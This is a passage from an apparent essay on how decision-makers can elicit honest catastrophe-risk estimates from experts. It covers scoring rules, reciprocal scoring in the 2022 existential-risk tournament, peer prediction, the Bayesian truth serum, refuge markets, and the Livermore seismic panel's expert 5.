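Boutilier suggests concentrating the penalty for lying near the point where the decision changes. In the running example, the decision-maker could require anyone who reports more than 4% to buy a ticket for 40 that pays 1000 in a catastrophe. An expert who believes 3% values the ticket at 30, so exaggerating costs him 10, compared with about 0.1 under the quadratic score. An expert who believes 5% would gladly buy it. The rule reveals only whether an expert's probability is above or below the threshold, but that is all a maxmin decision-maker choosing between two policies needs. The penalty still depends on someone settling the ticket. If there is only a 1% chance of that, lying costs 0.1 again, and if the catastrophe is extinction, the ticket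 can never pay out.

Boutilier cites a model by Hanson and Oprea in which an attempt to manipulate a prediction market can make its forecast more accurate by encouraging others to take part. This requires that others can move the price back and profit when the event resolves. Under the range rule, other experts cannot bring the upper bound back down.

### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast may also change the probability it describes. In the running example, precaution halves the risk, so an expert who believes the risk is 5% without it may be unable to report a probability that proves correct. If he reports 5%, the decision-maker takes precaution and the probability falls to 2.5%. If he reports 2.5% and nobody else reports more than 4%, she takes no precaution and the probability stays at 5%.

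Paying for accuracy can even give a reason to exaggerate to an expert who had none. Suppose the fifth expert has no interest in the policy and believes that the risk without precaution is 3%. If he reports 3%, the decision-maker chooses inaction and he expects a quadratic score of 970.9 out of 1000. If he reports 4.1%, she takes precaution, the risk falls to 1.5%, and he expects 984.5. He expects a higher score despite the less accurate report because precaution makes the event easier to predict. On the original panel, every expert except the one who believes the risk is 0.1% would expect to earn more by triggering precaution than by reporting honestly and leaving the policy at inaction.

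Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proves that strictly proper scores fail more generally when forecasts have such effects. Chan considers two patterns:

- A forecast may pull the true probability towards itself, as when a prediction of inflation leads people to spend their money before prices rise. Experts then shade their reports towards whichever outcome is already more likely. Chan's formula for the quadratic score implies that if a forecast pulls the probability a tenth of the way towards itself, an expert who would otherwise believe 3% should report zero.
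- A confident forecast may make the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. An expert on an unlikely event then reports too high a probability.

Chan proposes paying experts a fixed salary and using audits that penalize them more the further their reports are from the truth. An auditor might, for instance, find private messages that contradict an expert's public estimate. Audits would not require waiting for the event, but Chan acknowledges that they assume some knowledge of the true probability, and that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one.

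Forecasters can reduce the problem by forecasting only the near future. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that Bracher and colleagues did this with Covid-19, choosing horizons short enough that unforeseen changes in public health policy would have little effect. Such short-range forecasts are of little use to an official who wants decades of warning.

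The paper mainly studies another approach, in which each expert gives a separate probability for every action the decision-maker might take, and she scores only the one for the action she chooses. In the example, an honest expert would report 3% for inaction and 1.5% for precaution. If an expert instead reported 4.1% for inaction, she would choose precaution and score only the 1.5%, so the false figure would never be tested.

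To test the expert's figures for both policies, a policymaker could randomly choose the policy she considers worse, say 1% of the time. She would multiply the score by a hundred when she does, and scale it up slightly when she doesn't. The expert's average payment would then no longer depend on which policy she favours. But to keep her experts honest, she would have to be willing to forgo protection against a catastrophe one time in a hundred.

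### Experts who report a range

So far each expert has had a single probability in mind, but the arguments for ranges apply to individuals too. An expert may think the evidence supports anything from 1% to 3%, and a decision-maker who uses the range rule could include that whole range in her own.

It is hard to pay an expert for honestly reporting a range of probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities, and *Scoring imprecise credences*, by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, generalises the result slightly. Singh and colleagues prove a version of it: if honesty must do at least as well as any other report under every probability in the expert's range, the payment cannot depend on the report.

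The reason is clearest on a graph of expected payment against the event's probability. Any fixed report, whether a number or a range, gives a straight line. If the rule is strictly proper for single numbers, an honest expert's expected payment for reporting a single number follows a curve that bends upwards, and the line for each single-number report touches that curve at one point.

An expert who believes exactly 2% must not prefer reporting "1% to 3%" to reporting 2%, so the line for "1% to 3%" can't be above the curve at 2%. An expert whose belief is the whole range must not prefer reporting 2%, so the line can't be below the curve there either. The same holds at every other point from 1% to 3%, so the line would have to match the curve across the whole range, which a straight line can't do.

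Under the ordinary quadratic score, an expert's report depends on how he handles his own uncertainty. Schervish and colleagues prove that an expert who applies maxmin to his expected score reports the point in his range nearest to 50%. For a rare catastrophe, this is the top of the range, so someone who thinks the probability is between 0.1% and 3% reports 3%, which is also the figure a maxmin decision-maker wants. But they also show that under a more permissive standard, which rules out a report only if another is better under every probability in the range, any report from 0.1% to 3% is acceptable. An advocate with a wide range can therefore choose the end that suits him without reporting anything he considers unreasonable.

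Singh and colleagues' proposal avoids the impossibility by choosing the decision rule at random. In the version they prove strictly proper, the decision-maker draws random weights, uses them to reduce the expert's range to a single probability, and chooses the best act for that probability. The expert earns a fixed fee plus a share of the resulting gain or loss, and evaluates his own uncertain prospects with the same weights. Because every set of weights is possible, a mistake at either end of his range could lead to a worse act and a smaller payment.

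The scheme works best when the decision-maker can make small adjustments to her action. If she can choose only between precaution and inaction, an expert whose range is 0.1% to 1% would earn the same by reporting 1% to 3%, because every weighting of either range falls below the 4% at which she would take precautions. She must also be willing to act on probabilities from the middle of the range, which a committed maxmin decision-maker would not do.

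An expert can't receive a share of a gain or loss until the decision-maker knows whether the catastrophe occurred. If the catastrophe is extinction, he could be paid only if humanity survived, in which case inaction would have cost nothing and precaution would have cost 2. If he cared only about his share, he would report whatever range made inaction most likely, even if he believed the danger was severe.

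## Scoring experts without waiting for the catastrophe

Nobody can settle a bet on extinction, so some researchers propose paying experts based on something observable sooner, such as other people's forecasts, questions that resolve within a few years, or the price of a place in a shelter. Several of these methods compare each expert with other experts. This can discourage exaggeration, but it can also discourage experts from reporting sincere but unusual views, which decision-makers use a range to capture.

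### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer his forecast is to the other group's median. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question is how many people pandemics will kill over the next century.

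A forecaster who knows only that the other group is skilled has to work out what a careful person would conclude. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the result a Schelling point, an answer people settle on when they must match one another without talking. If each forecaster expects the others to aim for accuracy, they all settle on the most accurate answer they can find.

Experts rewarded for agreeing with each other could also converge on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths. They might all guess zero, all take 100 million from a quick web search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, no forecaster gains by being the only one to change their answer. To rule out the first two outcomes, Karger and colleagues assume that one forecaster always does the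 work, that the others know this, and that everyone who does the work expects to reach the same answer. The last assumption is hard to accept here, because a decision-maker turns to a range when careful experts have reached different answers.

In their formal model, a forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake and also about the prize. She loses α(f − θ)² if she reports f and the truth is θ, and π(f − m)² if the others' average is m. Her best report is a weighted average of her two expectations:

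f = (α·E[θ] + π·E[m]) / (α + π).

Each forecaster in the model has one unbiased piece of evidence and no reason to think the others' evidence points to a different answer. Her best guess about the truth is then also her best guess about their average, so she reports what she believes.

An expert who knows he is in the minority has an incentive to shift his report toward the median he expects from the other group. Suppose the fifth expert in the running example believes 3% but expects the other group's median to be 1%. If he cares equally about the truth and the prize, he reports 2%. If he cares nine times as much about the prize, he reports 1.2%. In the model, larger prizes improve forecasts by making people work harder, but they also move this expert's report further from his belief.

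Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters may ignore evidence they think the other group lacks, such as an untranslated article. They recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. Sharing evidence does not help an expert whose colleagues have read the same article and found it unconvincing.

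### What conformity costs an advocate and a dissenter

The table uses the quadratic score from the previous section, with k set to 1000 and the outcome replaced by the other group's median, which every expert expects to be 1%. It shows how much less an expert earns on average than he would with the highest-earning report.

| Basis of payment | Believes 3%, reports 4.1% | Believes 5%, reports 5% |
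|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, payment certain | 0.12 | 0 |
| Accuracy, 1% chance of payment | 0.001 | 0 |
| Other group's median | 0.96 | 1.6 |

The penalty for exaggerating is about eight times as large under reciprocal scoring as under an accuracy score that is certain to pay out, and about 800 times as large as under one with a 1% chance of paying out. It is still too small to deter an advocate who values precaution at 10. The decision-maker would have to raise k to about 11,000 to do that.

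The expert who honestly reports a belief of 5% loses more than the advocate who lies. If he has no stake in the policy and wants only the money, he reports 1% instead. The payment can therefore suppress a sincere warning while an advocate with a modest stake keeps exaggerating. If all five experts cared only about the money, they would all report about 1%, and the range would shrink almost to a point even though nobody had changed their mind.

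### Evidence for reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would soon resolve. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. One group competed on accuracy and another on reciprocal scores, while the third group's prizes went to people drawn at random.

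The median scores were −0.53 for accuracy payment, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for random prizes, where lower is better and one unit is the third group's standard deviation. On a second measure, which used each person's whole distribution instead of the middle estimate, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy payment (−0.51 against −0.61).

This is good evidence that people can be as careful when predicting other people's forecasts as when predicting events. But the reciprocal group was trying to match 17 superforecasters, who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments and were themselves competing on accuracy. Real outcomes therefore gave the superforecasters a reason to be accurate, and indirectly gave the reciprocal group one too. If the question is extinction, neither group has that reason. The prizes also averaged little more than a dollar per participant,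 so the experiment is weak evidence about experts with something to gain from a policy.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American Covid-19 deaths under 13 policies. The teams largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They were much less successful at predicting the number of deaths. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 for 2020, when just under 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 had died by late September.

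Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at only 15%.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts debated threats to humanity and estimated their probabilities. The table combines medians from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from a summary of the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the institute. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

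| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds, even though they could win money for persuading others. The theory of reciprocal scoring requires hard work and shared arguments to lead all participants to the same answer, and that did not happen here.

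On each long-range question, the organisers asked participants for their own forecast and for a prediction of what superforecasters and experts would say. The reciprocal score depended on the prediction of others' answers. This protects dissenters, because someone who believes 30% can say so and still earn a high score by predicting that others will say 3%. But it also lets an advocate report 100% as his own forecast with almost no effect on his score. If the decision-maker builds her range from the participants' own forecasts, the score cannot deter exaggeration by someone with even a small stake in the policy.

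If she instead used the scores to decide whom to trust, the estimates would fall considerably. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts.

Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, and they predicted experts' views no better than the experts did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people especially worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

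People who assume that others think as they do will score badly if their own views are unusual, whether or not those views are correct. Suppose each of the five experts in the running example predicts that the median will equal their own belief. The expert who believes 1% gets a perfect score, and the one who believes 3% gets the worst score. Dropping that expert would lower the upper bound from 3% to 2%. *Improving judgments of existential risk* calls such scores a "silver standard" and advises trusting them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help predict real outcomes.

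### Peer prediction

Peer prediction also pays an expert by comparing him with a colleague, but he doesn't have to give the same answer. A method that Nolan Miller and colleagues published in 2005, summarised by Koren (2026) in *Theorist Toolbox*, rewards each person for how well his report predicts that of a randomly chosen colleague.

In the earlier panel, each expert runs a private test for a hidden danger. An expert whose test raises an alarm thinks there is a 50% chance that a given colleague's test did too, while an expert with no alarm puts that chance at about 36%. The decision-maker can therefore treat a report of an alarm as a 50% forecast that the colleague will report one, treat a report of no alarm as a 36% forecast, and use the quadratic score to grade the forecast against the colleague's actual report.

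With k at 1000, an expert who misreports his test loses 19 on average, provided his colleagues are honest. That outweighs a stake of 10 in the policy, even though nobody ever learns whether the danger was real. The loss is this large because the two possible reports imply forecasts 14 percentage points apart, far more than the gap between 3% and 4.1%.

Unfortunately, honesty is only one of the patterns into which the experts can settle.

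| What all the experts report | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Their true test result | 761 |
| No alarm | 869 |
| Alarm | 750 |

In each row, an expert who alone departs from the pattern expects to earn less. The experts earn the most when they all report no alarm, which gives the decision-maker no information. If they all want precaution, they can all report an alarm and each earn only 11 less than they would by reporting honestly. Koren notes that later researchers have devised more robust versions to address uninformative patterns.

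The method also requires the experts to start from the same assumptions. The decision-maker can calculate the 50% and 36% here only because everyone agrees on how common the danger is and how reliable the tests are. Koren adds that an expert must be able to infer something about his colleague's evidence from his own, since otherwise he can do at least as well by always giving the same report. Neither condition is likely to hold when experts have seen the same evidence and disagree about what it means.

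### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, spares the decision-maker from knowing those figures, though the experts must still share a starting point. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate score rewards good predictions.

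Suppose the question is whether the probability of a catastrophe exceeds 4%. If 20% of the panel say yes, but the panel predicted on average that 10% would, an expert who says yes scores ln(20/10), or 0.69. An expert who says no scores ln(80/90), or −0.12. The minority scores higher because its answer is more common than the panel predicted.

Honest reports earn more because people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do. In a large, honest panel of the experts with private tests, someone with an alarm expects to earn 0.07 by reporting it and −0.21 by denying it. Someone without an alarm expects to earn 0.05 by saying so and −0.17 by claiming to have one. If each unit is worth 100, lying costs the first expert about 28 and the second about 22, so either loss would outweigh a stake of 10.

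Karger and colleagues cite a study by Frank and colleagues in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. An organised camp is harder to keep honest. Suppose 10% of a panel sincerely say yes, and everyone predicts that 10% will. If another 10% secretly agree to lie and say yes too, the answer becomes surprisingly common, and each of them scores 0.69 for giving it.

The truth serum penalizes minority views less than reciprocal scoring does, but a lone dissenter may still score poorly. On a panel of fifty, his answer has a 2% share, so it earns a positive score only if the panel's average prediction of that share is below 2%. The method also needs many people choosing from a short list of answers, so it is poorly suited to five experts who each give a different probability.

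### Track records on questions that resolve

A decision-maker could test experts on questions with known answers, as some studies of sea-level rise do, rather than compare the experts with one another. She could then give the most accurate experts more weight, or keep only their probabilities in the range.

Scoring experts on test questions rewards ability but gives them no incentive to be honest about the catastrophe itself. An advocate can answer every test question to the best of his ability, earn the decision-maker's trust, and then exaggerate on the one question that will never resolve. Only concern for his reputation holds him back, and his good record makes the exaggeration more influential.

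The 2022 tournament offers some evidence on whether short-range accuracy shows whom to trust about distant risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of the long-range risks.

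Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. The experts, who also put the risk from AI higher, did better on these benchmarks but worse on the price of clean hydrogen. They expected it to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a coding benchmark on which some forecasts were close to 90% and the best score was nearer 80%.

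If experts' accuracy is unrelated to their beliefs about risk, selecting the most accurate ones will not systematically raise or lower the typical estimate, but it will tend to narrow the range, as dismissing experts at random would. The five best forecasters on a panel of fifty are much less likely than the full panel to include anyone who puts the probability above 4%, so a maxmin decision-maker who consulted only those five would take precaution less often, simply because the panel is smaller.

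More results may not settle the disagreement soon. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical which events by 2030 would change their minds. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median pair differed by 22.7 percentage points on the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would be expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

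### Whether forecasting skill carries over

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no track record could show skill at forecasting an unprecedented event. If someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe it, because the two subjects are too different. They think the same applies to extinction from AI, for which there are no comparable past cases and no reliable theory.

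They also argue that nobody can tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate small risks. One forecaster might always report the true probability, while another does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the quadratic score.

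Those figures depend on the mix of questions, since the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. A test consisting only of rare events would be much more informative. If someone gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happened, that would be fairly strong evidence of exaggeration, because if 1% were right, at least one would happen about 95% of the time. A decision-maker could therefore detect a general habit of inflating small risks, but she still could not tell whether the same expert was inflating the probability of extinction, which is the harder part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

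Narayanan and Kapoor see several reasons why estimates of AI risk might be too high. People who are worried about AI are more likely to enter the field, and stating a high probability has become a way to show commitment to the cause. An expert may therefore gain standing among peers by exaggerating, even without any influence on policy. They also expect reciprocal scoring to work less well in future, because forecasters can start from the medians the 2022 tournament published and adjust them only slightly. Later panels might then agree more closely without having learned anything.

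One reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, also defended such estimates in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that policymakers already rely on unstated forecasts, and that published figures let people see where they disagree. But he acknowledged that researchers do not know how to elicit very low probabilities. In a public survey discussed beneath the institute's announcement, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million.

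Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, agree that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved to judge their accuracy. They recommend using forecasts to identify scenarios worth preparing for, as military planners do, rather than optimising around a single number. That advice suits a decision-maker who keeps a range. It gives her less reason to let the policy depend on whether the highest report is 3.9% or 4.1%, a difference that none of these methods can verify.

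### Tickets to a refuge

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a way to bet on disasters so severe that money would become worthless. Traders would buy and sell tickets to a refuge equipped to keep some people alive. A ticket is most valuable if the disaster happens, so its price today should rise when traders think a disaster is more likely.

Suppose a place would be worth 100,000 to a typical buyer in a disaster and nothing otherwise. If he believes the probability of disaster is 3%, he will pay up to 3,000. An expert who believes it is 10% will pay up to 10,000, so he expects to profit by buying at the market price. Unlike reciprocal scoring, this rewards him for acting on a belief that others reject. But if he plans to resell the place before any disaster, he has to predict other people's opinions, as he would under reciprocal scoring.

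A larger market can deter people with more at stake from distorting the price. An advocate who believes the probability is 3% and wants the price to suggest 4.1% must pay 1,100 more for each ticket than he thinks it is worth. If he has to buy 500 tickets to keep the price at that level, he expects to lose 550,000. That would deter most individual experts, but perhaps not an industry with billions at stake.

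The price is hard to turn into a probability because it also depends on whether buyers expect the refuge to work, whether they could reach it in time, and how much they can afford. A place would sell for 1,500 if disaster had a 3% probability and the refuge a 50% chance of saving the owner, but also if disaster had a 1.5% probability and the refuge were sure to work. Comparing ticket prices removes some of this ambiguity. If a ticket valid only in a pandemic costs two thirds as much as one valid in any disaster, traders seem to think that about two thirds of the disasters in which the refuge would help are pandemics. But this gives only relative risks, while the decision-maker needs to know whether the total exceeds 4%, and the price doesn't reflect catastrophes that no refuge could survive.

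A market also produces a single price, whereas the range rule keeps every opinion. To protect the range from exaggeration, the decision-maker could require anyone who reports more than 4% to buy a ticket for a place, much as Boutilier's rule would make an expert buy a ticket that pays cash. She would have to set the price at 4% of what a place would be worth to that expert in a disaster, which she does not know. If she charged everyone 4,000, a wealthy expert who valued a place at 500,000 would pay even if he believed the probability was only 1%, while a poorer expert who believed it was 10% might be unable to afford the ticket.

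## Expert panels in which one view moved the result

In the 1980s, one expert panel member's answers substantially raised the estimated earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Officials were still arguing in 1992 about whether to leave him out. Such cases show how much one expert's answer can change an estimate in practice, but rarely show why the expert gave it.

### How the Livermore study pooled its experts

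Engineers who design a nuclear plant need to know how likely the ground beneath it is to shake harder than the plant can withstand. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis produces a curve showing the annual probability of exceeding each level of shaking. East of the Rocky Mountains, large earthquakes are so rare that experts can interpret the same records very differently.

A major earthquake struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. A National Research Council panel recounts that the US Geological Survey later reconsidered whether another could happen elsewhere on the eastern seaboard, which prompted two large studies. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, sponsored the other.

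Livermore used two panels. Zoning experts mapped where earthquakes could start and estimated how often they would occur, while ground-motion experts chose formulas for how shaking weakens with distance. According to Krinitzsky's *Earthquake Probability in Engineering*, a hostile review of the method, Livermore paired each of 11 zoning experts with each of five ground-motion experts and ran 50 simulations for each pair, which gave 2,750 hazard curves per site. It then reported their mean, median and percentiles.

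Each ground-motion expert therefore supplied 550 curves, a fifth of the total. Suppose all the curves counted equally and one expert's were higher than everyone else's. The 85th percentile, which Livermore used as the upper end of its uncertainty range, would then be one of that expert's curves. The median would rise to the 62.5th percentile of the other four experts' curves. Because the curves were often far apart, that increase could be large.

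According to Krinitzsky, Livermore asked its experts to rate their own expertise and weighted their opinions by those ratings. An advocate could also have gained influence by rating himself highly.

A single extreme estimate can move the mean much more than the median, because hazard estimates can differ by factors of ten or a hundred. Suppose four experts put the annual probability of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 4,800, roughly twenty times the other four experts' estimate.

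The two studies ranked the sites in much the same order. Livermore's mean hazard estimates were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude, but the medians were much closer.

### Ground-motion expert 5

To reconcile the two studies, engineers following *DOE-STD-1024-92* (1992), a Department of Energy standard for its own sites, found the ground acceleration that each study's median curve gave for a target annual probability and took the geometric mean of the two accelerations. They then multiplied this mean by a correction factor to allow for uncertainty. The standard's term for the result is "pseudo-mean".

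The Department of Energy calculated the ratio of Livermore's hazard estimate to EPRI's at each nuclear site, and the correction factors, both with and without ground-motion expert 5. The first three rows of the table give the ratio at the middle site for shaking of one fifth of the acceleration of gravity.

| | With expert 5 | Without expert 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore's median hazard divided by EPRI's, all sites | 1.67 | 1.06 |
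| Same ratio, rock sites | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Same ratio, soil sites | 1.68 | 1.24 |
| Correction factor, low and moderate hazard | 2.19 | 1.80 |
| Correction factor, high hazard | 1.89 | 1.63 |

At the middle site, removing one expert almost eliminated the difference between the two studies' medians. The effect was greatest on rock, where his formula differed most from the others.

One reviewer, whose comment the Department of Energy printed in an appendix, said that including expert 5 raised the pseudo-mean acceleration by about 25 to 40%. Including him raises the official correction factors by 22% for low and moderate hazard and by 16% for high hazard, which accounts for much of that increase. The rest would have to come from the higher Livermore median curve, so the reviewer's figure is plausible.

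The officials changed their minds twice. They left expert 5 out of an early draft, then put him back in the next, arguing that a bias towards caution would keep engineering assessments stable until the dispute between the two studies was resolved, which they expected to take up to two years. Their argument resembles the case for maxmin, because they kept the high estimate for being high. The reviewer objected that engineers already add a little caution at each step of an evaluation, and that these additions can double or triple the final demands on a building, or raise them even further. The reviewer wanted unbiased inputs, followed by a check on whether the conclusions changed under less favourable ones.

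The final standard left expert 5 out again. Its drafters knew how much his formula affected the result, and they also had evidence against it. The Department of Energy reports that several formulas fitted eastern data at low frequencies, but his fitted particularly poorly. An analysis of the 1988 Saguenay earthquake in Quebec also found his formula generally inconsistent with the observations, although no single formula fitted them at every distance. Expert 5 had himself changed the formula by then.

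Apart from Expert 5's influence, Livermore's figures were also high because they allowed for wide uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance. When Livermore's staff tried narrower ranges, the mean hazard fell by 30 to 50%. If the logarithm of the hazard follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the mean hazard is exp(σ²/2) times the median. An expert who raises σ from 1 to 1.5 without changing his median raises the mean from 1.6 to 3.1 times the median. An advocate could therefore raise a mean considerably by claiming to be very unsure, which looks more like modesty than exaggeration.

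### Extreme, mistaken or dishonest

The case is good evidence that one expert can move an official estimate. The objections in the standard are about how well this expert's formula fitted the data, and they would be just as strong if he believed every figure he gave, so the case is not evidence that he was dishonest.

Experts can disagree widely without anyone lying. Krinitzsky describes a 1975 study in which David Okrent gave seven leading specialists the same information about eleven nuclear sites. At ten of the sites, the highest estimate of ground acceleration was eight to ten times the lowest.

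Some extreme answers are mistakes. In Krinitzsky's survey of practitioners, three estimated that a major earthquake would shake a site 150 kilometres away at 0.03 to 0.05 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. People barely notice shaking that weak, yet historical accounts suggest that earthquakes in 1811 and 1812 shook the area severely. Krinitzsky concluded that the three had used formulas for the western United States without realising that shaking carries much further in the east.

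An estimate far from the average can also be right. Krinitzsky recounts an exercise in which seven engineers, given extensive laboratory and field data, predicted how much a clay layer under an embankment would settle. Their estimates differed by a factor of seven and averaged 2.75 inches. The clay actually settled 0.66 inches, which two of the engineers had predicted almost exactly.

Krinitzsky suspects some experts' motives. He complains of "fee-hungry knaves" and says that experts are likely to specify the earthquake shaking they think the customer should have. But he doesn't measure this, and doing so would be hard when honest estimates differ tenfold.

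### Separating the roles of the experts

The sponsors of the two studies and the Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better procedure. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concludes that the main pitfalls were in how analysts used experts rather than in the earth science.

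The report separates three roles that earlier studies had mixed together:

- A proponent argues for one model or position.
- An evaluator weighs all the positions in the field against the data.
- An integrator works out how to represent the views of the whole informed community.

The same scientist may take each role at different times, but everyone should know which role they are playing. For the most difficult questions, a technical facilitator-integrator runs the panel and is responsible for the final result.

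The panel answers in two stages. First, after studying the data and debating the models, each expert gives a best estimate and its uncertainty. Each then estimates what the wider community would conclude, and how uncertain it would be, if all its members had had the same information and discussion. This lets an expert defend an estimate that is higher than most of his colleagues' and still describe the field fairly.

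Asking about the community also makes exaggeration a little easier to detect. In the running example, nobody can check whether the fifth expert really believes 3%. If he says that a fifth of the field believes 10%, his colleagues can disagree, and the facilitator can ask other scientists. But the question is about a hypothetical, better-informed community, so he could still answer that the others would agree with him if they had seen the evidence.

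Budnitz and colleagues tried the method in two workshops on ground motion. Even after long discussion, the experts differed about which single model they would use, but they gave very similar answers when asked to divide weight among all the models. This is encouraging, though the workshops only tested the method, so an expert pushing one view had less to gain than in a real licensing dispute.

### What to do with an outlier

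SSHAC defines an outlier as someone whose interpretation is far from the rest of the panel's and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. SSHAC's example is an expert who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give him 20% of the influence.

The committee answers that the panel represents a much larger community. If the outlier agrees that only one in a hundred specialists shares his view, the facilitator can give it a weight of 1% without anyone having to decide that he is wrong. In the earlier example, where one expert says 1 in 1,000 and four say 1 in 100,000, this lowers the mean from about 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000.

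A milder version applies to someone who insists on a single model and refuses to weigh the others. If four new experts joined, one sharing each of the other four members' views, the holdout would be one of nine, with a weight of 11%, and each of the other positions would have 22%. The mean in the example would fall only to about 1 in 8,300.

Lower weights would not help a decision-maker who keeps the whole range and uses maxmin, because the highest estimate sets the upper bound whether it has 1% of the weight or 20%. She would have to exclude that estimate, and SSHAC is reluctant to exclude people for their conclusions. It cites the rules for a panel on Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. These allowed the organisers to remove someone who championed one theory to the exclusion of all others, came unprepared or was hostile, but an expert who considered every theory and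 still gave a very high figure would stay.

The report also advises against spending time on outliers who barely affect the result. Because hazard estimates span several orders of magnitude, an unusually low one has little effect on the mean, so the facilitator can leave its weight unchanged. High outliers therefore get more scrutiny than low ones. That makes sense when the aim is a sound mean, but an expert who wanted to play down a danger would face fewer questions, though he would also gain less by doing so.

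Budnitz and colleagues tell facilitators to challenge any expert whose range is much wider than the spread of all the experts' and models' estimates, or so narrow that it excludes the views of colleagues the expert considers credible.

These rules shift much of the influence from the outlier to the facilitator, who helps choose the experts and can change their weights. A facilitator with a stake in the outcome could distort the result more than any panel member. The committee's main safeguards are full documentation and independent reviewers who follow the work from early on.

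### Criticism and later practice

The National Research Council's panel liked the idea of a facilitator and thought the workshops were valuable, but it was not sure that experts can assess the views of a whole community on every relevant question. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants who were especially worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which gives some support to this doubt.

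The panel also criticised SSHAC for not documenting how it drew its lessons from past studies, and found some of its statistics more sophisticated than the data justified. It suggested that combining opinions by judgment may be at least as valid as using a formula. It expected the full procedure to be so expensive that only major critical facilities would use it.

Its account of the original dispute supports SSHAC's main conclusion. Researchers at Livermore eventually traced the gap between the two studies to how each had questioned its experts. After they corrected for this, differences of orders of magnitude shrank to small factors. Dropping expert 5 had brought the medians together without fixing the procedure that gave him so much influence.

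SSHAC's approach remained in use, and Kammerer and Ake wrote later guidance on it for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NUREG-2117*. *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* describes a project that used the approach from 2008 to 2011 to build a new model of earthquake sources. The project followed the third of SSHAC's four levels. In the 1997 scheme, only the fourth level formally collects and combines a panel's estimates. At the third, integrators consult outside experts but build the range themselves, so no outsider's number enters the result automatically. An advocate has to persuade the integrators, which is harder than sending them a high figure.

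### Sea-level rise from ice sheets

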